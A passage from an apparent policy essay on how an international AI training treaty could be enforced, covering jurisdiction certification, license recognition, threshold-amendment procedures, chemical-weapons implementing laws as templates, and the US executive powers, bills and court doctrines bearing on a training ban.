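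Canada would have to admit American and Chinese inspectors without having a vote. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement is easier to adapt if few countries have to consent to changes, and they expect the Council might admit other powerful states. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China. Countries with their own AI industries, such as France, might well refuse to join on these terms.

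### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave individual training runs to national regulators. To be certified, a country would have to write the international standards into its statutes and show that it could reliably enforce them.

The standards could include three licenses, one for training and deploying large models, one for the companies that train them, and one for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centers would have to turn away unlicensed companies and projects. In Pinemoor's case, the international organization would examine the Canadian regulator, so no foreign inspector would need to read the company's code. The examination would cover whether the regulator has the staff and powers to catch a company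 that lies.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits national aviation regulators and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses whether a country's oversight meets ICAO standards, and can bar that country's airlines if it does not. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, also checks whether a country's laws work in practice, using 11 defined outcomes. Such a check usefully goes further than Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a party to report its laws but not to show that they work.

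Countries would have a reason to seek certification because their trade would depend on it. Certified countries would not export chips or models to uncertified ones, and would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from them. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country might have to write these trade bans into its own law to get a certificate. Normally, a government that wants to punish a rule-breaker has to persuade others to share the cost. With the bans already in law, trade would stop by default, and a government that wanted to spare the offender would have to persuade the others. However, if one very large market left, others might follow, and the system could collapse.

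Scher and colleagues also use the chip trade as an incentive, with sales between parties presumed acceptable and sales to outsiders not. But because they base access on membership, a party with inadequate laws would keep its access to chips until somebody found a violation. Under certification, it would lose access for the inadequate laws alone.

I would expect certification to work better on small countries than on large ones.

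The United States can bar a small country's airlines at very little cost, but few governments could afford to stop importing American or Chinese goods. The import ban could cover most of what a country sells, because so many companies now use AI. Restricting chip sales is a more practical way to apply pressure, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. But China is developing its own supply, so losing access to those chips would hurt it less each year.

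The plan also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector and think military arms control will take longer. This limit is reasonable for a first agreement, but a government could escape the rules by moving a training run to its defense ministry.

Countries too small to build a regulator could ask the international organization to monitor their companies directly. This might also make these countries' claims of compliance more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's work to that of an elevator inspection company, whose certificate people trust more than a sign from the building's owner.

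A treaty could combine certification with inspection of individual runs. Inspectors might make only occasional spot checks in a country with a strong regulator but examine every large run in a country with a weak one. This would spare Pinemoor some intrusion and give Canada a reason to fund its regulator properly.

### Recognizing each other's licenses

Suppose Pinemoor later wants to train its next model in Texas. Under mutual recognition, the operator of the Texas data center could accept Pinemoor's Canadian license. Otherwise, Pinemoor would need a second license from an American authority that asks many of the same questions.

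Aviation again offers a precedent. Trager and colleagues cite a Chinese law that recognizes foreign crew licenses and airworthiness certificates if they were issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's. Countries keep the right to make exceptions. In 2015, after a Russian charter flight from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt crashed, Britain stopped its flights to and from that airport without waiting for an international ruling.

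Companies might apply wherever licenses are easiest to get. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with undemanding rules, and ports respond by inspecting or detaining ships from states that fall short of international standards. An AI treaty could limit the problem by letting countries rely on each other's factual findings while making their own licensing decisions. The United States might accept Canada's count of the chips and its inspection of Pinemoor's security, but decide for itself whether the training run should go ahead.

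Even recognizing facts requires common definitions. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but most AI training uses less precise numbers. Under a literal reading, a run carried out entirely in 16-bit arithmetic would count as zero FLOP, while Scher and colleagues would count every operation. Two countries could therefore adopt the same threshold of 10^24 FLOP and disagree about which runs need a license.

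Besides counting rules, common minimum standards could cover license conditions that officials can already check, such as the protection of model weights, but not yet the safety of the finished model. Countries could still set stricter rules, as Miotti's draft expressly allows.

### Who may change a threshold

Ratifying a treaty amendment can take years. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think that compute thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months. A treaty therefore has to let somebody change the thresholds without asking every parliament to ratify the change.

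Miotti would eventually give this power to the new agency, which could also lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The annotated treaty gives the head of the treaty body the same 30-day emergency power as Scher and colleagues' draft, but a majority of the council can make the change last if 24 hours of talks produce no consensus. Every party must accept changes to the treaty's main text, but an amendment recommended by the council passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

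Scher and colleagues go much further by letting their Executive Council amend the articles themselves. An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree, so the United States and China could rewrite the obligations of every other party. A country that objected could leave only by giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. Many parliaments would balk at ratifying this, and some constitutions may not allow it. Limiting the Council's amendment power to numerical thresholds would make the draft much easier to accept.

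The Montreal Protocol has a better arrangement. If its parties cannot reach consensus on tightening the schedule for substances it already covers, they can do so by a two-thirds vote, provided the majority includes most of the developing and most of the developed countries voting. The change binds every party after six months, without ratification. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* notes that the parties adopted such adjustments at their second and fourth meetings. Adding a new group of substances takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used this slower route for hydrofluorocarbons. UNEP's *Decision XXXIV/15* (2022) restates the licensing rule for those substances.

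An AI treaty could make the same distinction, letting the parties lower the compute threshold by vote but requiring a ratified amendment to regulate something new, such as running models. A six-month delay is rather long for AI, though. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it drops by about 42% in that time. The parties could allow for this by setting the threshold at the level they expect to need when it takes effect, or the treaty could shorten the delay to a month or two. Either way, each party's own law would have to let its regulator adopt the new threshold without a new act of parliament.

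## The laws every party would need

If Canada ratified an AI treaty but passed no law to implement it, Pinemoor could carry out a training run that the treaty prohibits without breaking Canadian law. Canada would breach the treaty, but its police would have no crime to investigate and its judges could not order the company to stop.

### Why ratification is not enough

A treaty's effect on a country's domestic law depends on that country's constitution. The OPCW's *Survey of National Implementing Legislation* (2001) distinguishes dualist from monist systems. In a dualist system, such as Canada's or Britain's, a treaty governs relations between states and has no domestic effect until the state adopts its own measures. In a monist system, treaties are part of national law and override conflicting statutes. Many countries fall in between.

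Direct application works for clauses that are complete in themselves, such as one that makes foreign inspectors immune from arrest. It doesn't work for a clause that requires states to ban something, because such a clause doesn't specify who commits the crime or how long the sentence is. Most legal systems also allow courts to punish people only under a law that defined the crime and its penalty beforehand. Even the Netherlands, a standard example of a monist country, whose constitution gives treaties priority over Dutch statutes, passed an act in 1995 to carry out the ban on chemical weapons.

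The OPCW survey covers 18 topics and concludes that most jurisdictions need specific legislation on three of them: the prohibitions, the penalties, and the application of both to conduct abroad. On the other topics, which include licensing and inspections, a country may need no new law if its existing law produces the required result.

Under Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, a state cannot excuse its failure to perform a treaty by saying it lacked the necessary domestic laws, because a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for that failure. The one narrow exception is in Article 46, which lets a state argue that it never validly consented because its representative obviously broke a fundamental rule about who may conclude treaties.

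Legislating before ratifying is safer. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on April 25, 1997, but did not publish the rules for its industry until December 30, 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). If the computation needed for a given AI capability fell threefold each year, it would fall about nineteenfold during a delay of that length.

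### The crime and the license

Chemical weapons law is the closest existing template for AI law, because it also combines a ban with licenses, declarations and foreign inspectors. The UK Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* covers most of this in 39 sections. The US Congress's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* is longer and protects companies more.

The treaty's ban binds companies only if national law makes violating it a crime. The British act has one level of offense for breaking a ban and another for acting without a license. Developing, making or possessing a chemical weapon can bring life in prison, while using one of the most toxic listed chemicals for a peaceful purpose without a license brings only a fine. An AI statute could reserve long prison sentences for training runs that no authority could have approved. But a fine alone would be too weak for unlicensed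 runs, because a rich developer could treat it as part of the cost of training.

The chemical laws depend on a person's purpose. Under the British act, for example, a chemist who intends only peaceful uses does not have a chemical weapon. AI law should not copy this approach, because a training run can produce a dangerous model whatever its developer intends. This is another reason to define the main offense by compute.

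Courts can't imprison a company, so the UK Parliament made directors and managers guilty too if they consented to the company's offense, ignored it or let it happen through neglect. Government laboratories are harder to punish because the act applies to the British state without making it criminally liable. A court can still declare the state's conduct unlawful, and individual officials can be prosecuted. An AI treaty that covers training by militaries would need national laws that bind the state at least this far. Otherwise, a government could forbid companies to do what its own defense ministry was doing.

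If a statute made unlicensed training a crime but gave nobody the power to issue licenses, the license requirement would amount to a ban. In the Chemical Weapons Act, Parliament gave the licensing power to a minister rather than a new agency. The minister can grant a license on whatever terms he thinks fit and change or revoke it by sending a notice. The office that does this work today collects information from about 350 organizations a year and issued licenses to 11 in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). An AI authority might have even fewer applicants, but each application would take much more work to assess than a laboratory's application to keep ricin.

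The authority also needs money and staff. In Britain, Parliament pays for enforcing chemical weapons controls, and any receipts go into the government's general fund. A regulator funded by fees would need a clause letting it keep them. ControlAI proposes building the regulator from the AI safety institutes that some governments already have. This would save time on recruitment, but a research institute usually depends on companies' cooperation, so the statute would have to let it demand documents and refuse license applications.

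### Chips, customers and borders

Inspectors need to know that a data center exists before they can count its chips. The British act addresses the equivalent problem by letting the minister make regulations that require people of a certain description to identify themselves. The minister can then order those people to supply information and keep records. For AI, the regulations might cover anyone who owns a cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, the monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

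The penalties need more thought. Under the British act, someone who ignores a demand for information faces a fine, while someone who lies in reply can go to prison for two years. A company hiding a large cluster would therefore do better to say nothing. The American act of 1998 set civil penalties of up to $5,000 for a record-keeping violation and $25,000 for each day of obstructing an inspection, which would matter little to an AI company. Larkfield's 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day to rent, so the daily penalty would add about half a percent to that cost. The act's threat of up to a year in prison for knowing violations is a better deterrent, at least for the executives.

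A developer may rent all its chips. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which Scher and colleagues would ban, costs about $1.4 million. Unless the law makes cloud providers check who their customers are, a provider could host such a run without knowing it.

Neither chemical weapons statute requires sellers to check all their customers. The closest rule is in the OPCW's checklist for legislators, *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*. Before exporting certain chemicals to a country outside the treaty, a seller must obtain a certificate about the end user from that country's government. Cloud providers would have to check domestic customers as well. In Avin's flow chart, computing providers block any developer on a sanctions list before it can seek permission to train. A list of names will not stop someone who sets up a new company, so providers would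 also need to identify who controls each account and report very large jobs.

Under the British act, a person who comes to suspect that something they possess is a chemical weapon can avoid conviction by promptly taking all reasonable steps to tell the minister or the police. A similar defense would give a cloud provider that became suspicious halfway through a job a strong reason to report it.

Without export and import controls, people could send registered chips to a country outside the treaty and bring in unregistered ones. The British act has no trade controls, and Britain instead licenses trade in the most toxic chemicals under an import order from 1954 and an export law from 2002. A country that already controls strategic exports can probably add AI chips to its list without a new statute.

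Model weights are harder to control because a company can send them abroad over the internet. LawAI notes that American export rules generally do not apply to software that its owner has released to the public without restrictions. A developer might therefore need a license to send weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. A party to an AI treaty would have to close this exception for dangerous models or restrict their publication in a separate law.

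### Inspectors and secrets

Foreign inspectors who enter Pinemoor are trespassing unless a law lets them in. In Britain, the minister signs an authorization that gives inspectors the access the treaty promises, and police may use reasonable force to help them. Nobody can challenge the inspection in court until it is over. The *Arms Control and Disarmament (Inspections) Act 1991* contains a nearly identical clause for inspections under a different treaty, so a drafter could probably reuse it for AI with few changes.

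The US Congress was more cautious in its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. The owner of an American site may refuse an inspection for any reason, and the government must then get a warrant. For a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The president may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so a president who used this power could put the United States in breach. Scher and colleagues would allow only 24 hours for access, so under their proposal an American judge who took two days over a warrant would also put the country in breach.

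National investigators need their own powers to search companies that the treaty body does not know about. British officials with a magistrate's warrant can search a site, copy documents and seize equipment, but the power covers only what they find there. A developer's logs and weights may be on servers in another country, so an AI statute should also let investigators order a company to hand over data it controls elsewhere.

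Companies will fight a treaty that exposes their trade secrets. The British act makes it a crime to disclose information obtained about a business under the act or the treaty, unless an exception applies, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. But the act also gives foreign inspectors much of the immunity that diplomats have, so a British court could not try an inspector for leaking Pinemoor's training methods unless the immunity were waived.

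American law partly fills this gap by letting a company sue the United States for the value of leaked secrets. Once the company has presented enough evidence to support its claim, the government has to disprove it. If the government loses, it must sanction the responsible inspector for at least ten years. Congress also required an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team. It barred employees of the environmental and workplace-safety agencies from accompanying the teams, presumably so that companies would not fear fines for unrelated violations.

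The American act bars inspectors from sending samples to a laboratory abroad. A similar rule would suit AI very well, since it could make inspectors test models on site so that the weights never left the country. The act also puts research data off limits unless the treaty requires access to it, which would not work for AI because inspectors would come to check training code. Compensation would also be expensive, because a frontier developer's methods may be worth billions of dollars. A government that wants the industry to accept inspections may have to take on that risk anyway.

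### Whistleblowers and conduct abroad

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows about a secret training run. If reporting it means losing a job or facing a lawsuit, the authority may never hear of it. Neither chemical weapons statute protects whistleblowers.

General employment law protects whistleblowers in some countries, but it usually assumes that they will report to their own government. American law, for example, gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to American officials or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation. The immunity does not cover disclosures to international organizations, so an engineer who sent training logs to a treaty body might have committed a crime. This matters most when the government is hiding the run. An AI statute should name the treaty body as a lawful recipient and cancel any contract term that forbids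 such reports. It should also make an exception to the secrecy offense, so that an official who reveals that her ministry left a cluster out of its declaration does not risk prison.

A ban that stopped at the border would let a company's staff fly to a country outside the treaty and train the same model there. The UK Parliament applied its main ban to British nationals and British companies anywhere in the world, although the treaty requires this only for individuals. The ban does not cover a subsidiary incorporated abroad, because it is not a British company, but it does cover the subsidiary's British employees. The lesser offense of working without a license applies only in Britain. An AI law could sensibly make the same distinction, since a British company training in Canada with a Canadian license should not automatically need a British one too.

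### Stopping a run and securing the model

A criminal trial comes too late to prevent a dangerous training run, so the authority needs the power to stop a run in progress. British procedure for a suspected chemical weapon is careful and slow. The minister can send the holder a notice with the reasons for the suspicion and an order not to part with the object. With consent or a warrant, officials can then seize it. They must wait six months and consider objections before deciding to destroy it, and if they have not authorized its destruction within a year, they must return it.

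This works for a barrel of chemicals, but a developer could copy a model before officials arrived. Larkfield's model has 500 billion parameters, and at two bytes each its weights would fill one terabyte. The developer could send them out of the building in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. In Britain, the penalty for parting with a suspicious object after receiving a notice is only a fine.

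An AI statute would need to authorize an order that takes effect immediately and without warning. The order should bind the data center's operator as well as the developer, because the operator can cut the power, and require both to preserve the weights and logs. American law lets the government ask a court for an injunction against making or preparing to make a chemical weapon. ControlAI would let a board at the regulator shut down models, and the board could probably act faster than a court. To limit abuse, a court could review each order within a few days.

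The British delay before destruction is worth keeping for models once they have been secured. Avin suggests that national bodies or international consortia should be ready to take ownership of dangerous models and operate them safely. The law would have to allow this and probably require compensation for the owner. A transfer to a national body would also leave a government holding a model that it had forbidden a company to build. Other parties would want inspectors to seal the copy, or at least to see a record of everyone who used it.

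### What can be left to regulators

The legislature has to write the main prohibitions and penalties itself and decide who may search a building. Much of the rest can go into rules that a minister or regulator makes under the statute. The OPCW checklist puts the duty to report in legislation but notes that countries normally set reporting thresholds and licensing procedures in regulations. The table applies this division to AI and lists the matching sections of the British act.

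| Instrument | UK act | What rules could settle for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Offense and penalty | 2, 11, 19, 31 | The compute threshold, within limits set by the statute |
| Licensing authority | 20, 38 | Application forms, required tests, appeal procedure |
| Registration | 21–23 | Who registers, which chips count, how often to report |
| Customer checks | None | Identity documents, size of job to report |
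| Export and import controls | Other laws | The list of controlled chips and models |
| Entry, search and seizure | 5, 24–27, 29 | Practical arrangements for visits |
| Trade secrets | 32 | Security standards for storing data |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Secure reporting channels |
| Conduct abroad | 3 | Extension to companies in overseas territories |
| Halting runs, securing models | 4–7, 12–15 | Technical standards for sealing and deletion |

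Countries that can change details by regulation can keep up with a treaty much more easily. After the 2018 Novichok poisonings in Britain, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in November 2019 to add that family of nerve agents to the most tightly controlled list. The change took effect for every party on June 7, 2020, as the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) records. Australia amended its chemical weapons and customs regulations in time, according to *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. The American rule followed on January 7, 2021, according to the official list of *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Amendments to the CWCR*.

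The seven-month delay probably did little harm, because few American companies were likely to be making Novichok. The same delay would be more serious for AI, because the computation needed for a given capability could fall by almost half in that time.

A badly written statute can block rules altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered the concentration at which American companies must declare mixtures containing certain toxic chemicals, without a vote in Congress. But the 1998 act exempts any mixture with less than 10% of such a chemical from reports and routine inspections, so the bureau can't go below that number, whatever the other parties agree. An AI statute that exempted every training run below 10^25 FLOP would create the same problem within a year or two.

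The British act has a better procedure for updates. The minister can revise its list of chemicals to match a treaty amendment, and the change stands unless either house of Parliament annuls it. Any other change to the act needs a vote in both houses. An AI statute could let a minister revise the compute threshold in the same way but require a legislative vote for new search powers or longer sentences.

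Legislators may still hesitate to let a regulator decide what counts as a serious crime. They could restrict it to setting the threshold within a fixed range, such as 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. If the regulator started at 10^24 and divided the threshold by three every year, it would reach 10^22 after a little over four years and would then have to ask the legislature for permission to go lower.

Small countries may not have anyone who can draft these laws. The OPCW publishes *Model Implementing Legislation* for its members and, when asked, comments on their draft laws. An AI treaty body could do the same before the treaty took effect, so that countries had their statutes ready when they ratified.

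## What the United States would have to enact

The United States has a complete statute to carry out the chemical weapons ban, but no comparable statute for AI. A president has powers over exports, defense production and national emergencies that could obstruct a training run, and the Trump administration used one of them against Anthropic in June 2026. None of these powers amounts to a ban on training or a licensing system, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

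### What a president can do without Congress

LawAI's study lists five existing authorities that look promising for overseeing frontier AI: the Defense Production Act, export controls, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), conditions on federal funding, and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers. The last two would do little to restrict a privately funded training run, because funding conditions bind only companies that want federal money and the Commission's consumer protection powers cover unfair or deceptive business practices.

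The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It is most useful for gathering information. A later LawAI commentary recounts that President Biden invoked it in an executive order requiring companies to report on their training activities, safety tests and model weights. Trump has rescinded that order, but a future president could revive the reports and use them to build the kind of register a treaty needs. However, Congress must regularly renew the act, and the extension in force in early 2026 ran only through September.

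Stopping a run under the act would be harder. The act lets a president prioritize government orders and allocate materials, services and facilities, so the government could perhaps order a data center to run safety research instead of a company's training. Using 100,000 chips for ten weeks would cost about $336 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the developer could look for chips elsewhere.

IEEPA allows a president to block transactions during a declared emergency, but the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad, and the transaction must involve property in which a foreigner has an interest. An American company training a model on its own chips in Texas doesn't obviously meet either condition.

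Export controls are the only one of these powers that a president has used to take a frontier model away from the public. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter immediately imposes a license requirement on one company, and Lawfare explains that the department can send it without the public comment period that a new regulation needs. The letter restricted sharing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it disabled both models for everyone. The department withdrew the controls on June 30, after what Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) describes as a review of national security concerns.

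The legal basis for the Anthropic letter is disputed. Just Security notes that the department has often sent such letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) found two legal grounds in the letter, one of them a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that covers emerging technologies. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the letter does not fit the department's own rules. The letter put the license requirement on the models themselves. The rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but someone who chats with Fable receives only its answers.

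The export theory would fit training better, because an engineer who can open the weights does receive the technology. But even a valid order would only keep foreign nationals off the project. It would hurt American laboratories, which employ many of them, but a team of American citizens could still legally carry out the training run.

These limits came up in an August 2026 argument about "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, wrote that the government could already require companies to do this "with essentially no further preparation". A commenter on its blog replied that no statute mentions training runs or caps on capability, and that Congress designed the Defense Production Act to increase factory output rather than limit what data centers produce.

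The commenter also cited *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the government needs clear permission from Congress before making major economic or political decisions. The commenter slightly overstated the decision, since only three of the six justices in the majority relied on that doctrine. But all six refused to read a very large power into general wording, which courts would have to do to uphold a training ban under IEEPA.

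Others in the thread answered that the government had already pressured Anthropic and OpenAI without clear legal authority. This is true, and a president could probably delay a training run for weeks before a court intervened. But such pressure would be a bad foundation for a treaty, because other governments would be relying on a power that a judge might reject or the next president might stop using.

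The commenter estimates that a new statute would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule, counting the time to pass it, set up an agency, write regulations and defend against lawsuits. That is a reasonable guess for ordinary legislation, but Congress can act faster. It passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress can also write a limit into the statute itself, so that it applies before any agency has issued a rule.

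### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill (H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate) uses this shortcut. Stan reports that its pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

That ending could make the pause last too long or end too soon. Few agencies are ever fully staffed, so a company could be left waiting for the department to hire a few accountants. But a cabinet secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and a president who disliked the pause could appoint someone to fill the offices quickly and issue weak rules. A more reliable condition would list the rules the department must have in force, such as a security standard for model weights and a schedule of tests during training.

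After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. American companies normally get their charters from a state, most often Delaware, but the federal government could revoke this one itself. The secretary could adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology changed.

It is less clear whether the department could refuse a particular training run. Roll Call describes a duty to submit plans before development and to get final approval before public deployment. A chartered company might therefore be able to start training as soon as it files its plan. The department could presumably threaten to revoke the charter, but that is a drastic response to one bad plan. If Congress wants a real training license, it should forbid each covered run until the department has approved its plan.

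The penalties would include prison sentences of up to 20 years. Wilkins reports that individual employees could also face ten-year bans from the industry. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors' September 3 announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but nuclear law is harsher, with a minimum of 25 years for making an atomic weapon without authority.

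The September 3 announcement adds coordination with allies and export controls to the duty to seek international agreements. A court would be very unlikely to order a president to negotiate. Presidents have usually treated such instructions from Congress as advice, and a president who shared Trump's views could satisfy this one with a few meetings.

If negotiations did succeed, the bill would probably need additions to implement the treaty. It gives the American secretary a right of access to AI companies, but a treaty would require the companies to admit foreign inspectors too. The ban in the announcement applies to any "person or entity". American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute excludes the government, so if a treaty covers military training, Congress should name the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in the statute.

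### The other proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Outside evaluators, who would have to meet federal standards and hold licenses, would assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Developers would not need a license to train models, so regulators would have none to revoke.

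Anthropic's leaked draft also relies on outside evaluators but would let them certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock's objection that evaluators would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A federal court deciding whether to block a model would give no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Hashim criticizes the draft but considers it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escapes from containment and automated AI research.

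The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would create a testing program at the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without complying with the program, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The fine would come to at least $365 million a year, which a company the size of OpenAI might afford. Complying seems to mean taking part in the tests rather than passing them. Congress Docket reports that the program would also develop containment protocols and propose further options for government oversight, possibly including nationalization.

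The table compares the four proposals. "None reported" means that published accounts describe no such power.

| Proposal | What triggers control | Who decides | Power to stop training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10^25 FLOP, or forbidden capabilities | New AI department | Yes, through the pause, the permanent ban and charters | Introduced September 2026 |
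| FRONTIER Act | Frontier AI with possible catastrophic risk | Licensed outside evaluators, under federal standards | None reported | Introduced July 2026, sent to two House committees |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Deployment of a system above 10^26 FLOP | Department of Energy | No, only deployment | Introduced September 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier AI with possible catastrophic risk | Federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions | None reported | Leaked October 2026, not introduced |

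None of the three bills has become law, and all three will expire when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass them first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them and start over in committee. A treaty, by contrast, remains before the Senate from one Congress to the next once a president has submitted it.

The Sanders-Casar bill may do better in the new Congress. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gave it little chance under Republican control, although several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it. Wilkins reports that Democrats will hold the majority after the November elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a superintelligence ban to top their agenda on the first day. Whether moderate Democrats will agree is uncertain. Even if they do, the bill would probably need 60 votes to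 get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. While Trump is president, a testing law like S. 2938 seems much more likely than a pause.

### Why an AI treaty would need a statute

In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexican prisoners, mostly because officials had not promptly told them they could contact their consulate. It required the United States to have the convictions reviewed. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused to reopen the case of one prisoner, José Medellín. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas, which executed Medellín a few months later. The justices held that the international judgment bound the United States but was not enforceable in American courts, because the relevant treaties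 did not make it so, Congress had passed no statute to do so, and the president could not do so alone.

An AI treaty could not create a federal crime by itself, and later decisions under the treaty would also have to be incorporated into American law. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that the United States had allowed more use of the pesticide methyl bromide than the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to in a decision after ratification. A federal appeals court held that such decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. It added that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about giving legislative power to an international body. If the parties to an AI treaty voted to lower the compute threshold, American courts presumably could not enforce that decision either.

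*Bond v. United States* (2014) concerns how far an implementing statute can go. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the belongings and doorknob of a woman who had had an affair with her husband, giving the woman a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the Chemical Weapons Convention's implementing law, which seemed to cover any harmful use of a toxic chemical. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons offense.

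The Court left open the larger question of whether to limit the principle behind *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), as Bond's lawyers had asked. In that case, the Court let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, reasoning that Congress may pass laws to carry out a valid treaty even where it might otherwise lack the power. Two justices in Bond's case would have limited that principle.

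Congress can mostly avoid this dispute by relying on its power over interstate commerce. Frontier training uses chips, electricity and cloud services that cross state lines, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Court let Congress ban even marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. *Bond* matters more if the threshold falls far enough to cover a hobbyist with 20 chips in a garage. The ban should then say clearly that it applies to private individuals and small clusters, so that a judge does not interpret it to exclude them.

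### Challenges from developers

A developer facing prison would probably challenge the definition of superintelligence as too vague. Courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil, as the Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). Congress could therefore enforce the ban on superintelligence mainly through stop orders and fines, and reserve prison for those who knowingly exceed a compute limit.

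Free speech is a weaker objection to a training ban than it might seem. The objection comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects computer code.

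But the government can still regulate protected code to some extent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order barring a website from posting it, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. A limit on training is even easier to defend, since a developer can train a model without publishing anything.

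The objection is stronger against a ban on publishing weights, and strongest against the ban on AI research in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The closest precedent for stopping research papers is probably *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a judge temporarily blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. Congress would be wise to put any research restrictions in a separate part of the statute, so that a court could strike them down and leave the training ban in force.

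Inspections raise a Fourth Amendment problem. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in, although they can get one without evidence of a crime. A few closely regulated industries are exempt from this rule, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court said it had recognized only four: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. The Court might eventually add AI, but Congress should not count on it. The complete access that the Sanders-Casar bill would give the secretary would be more likely to survive a court challenge if a judge were on call to issue warrants within hours.

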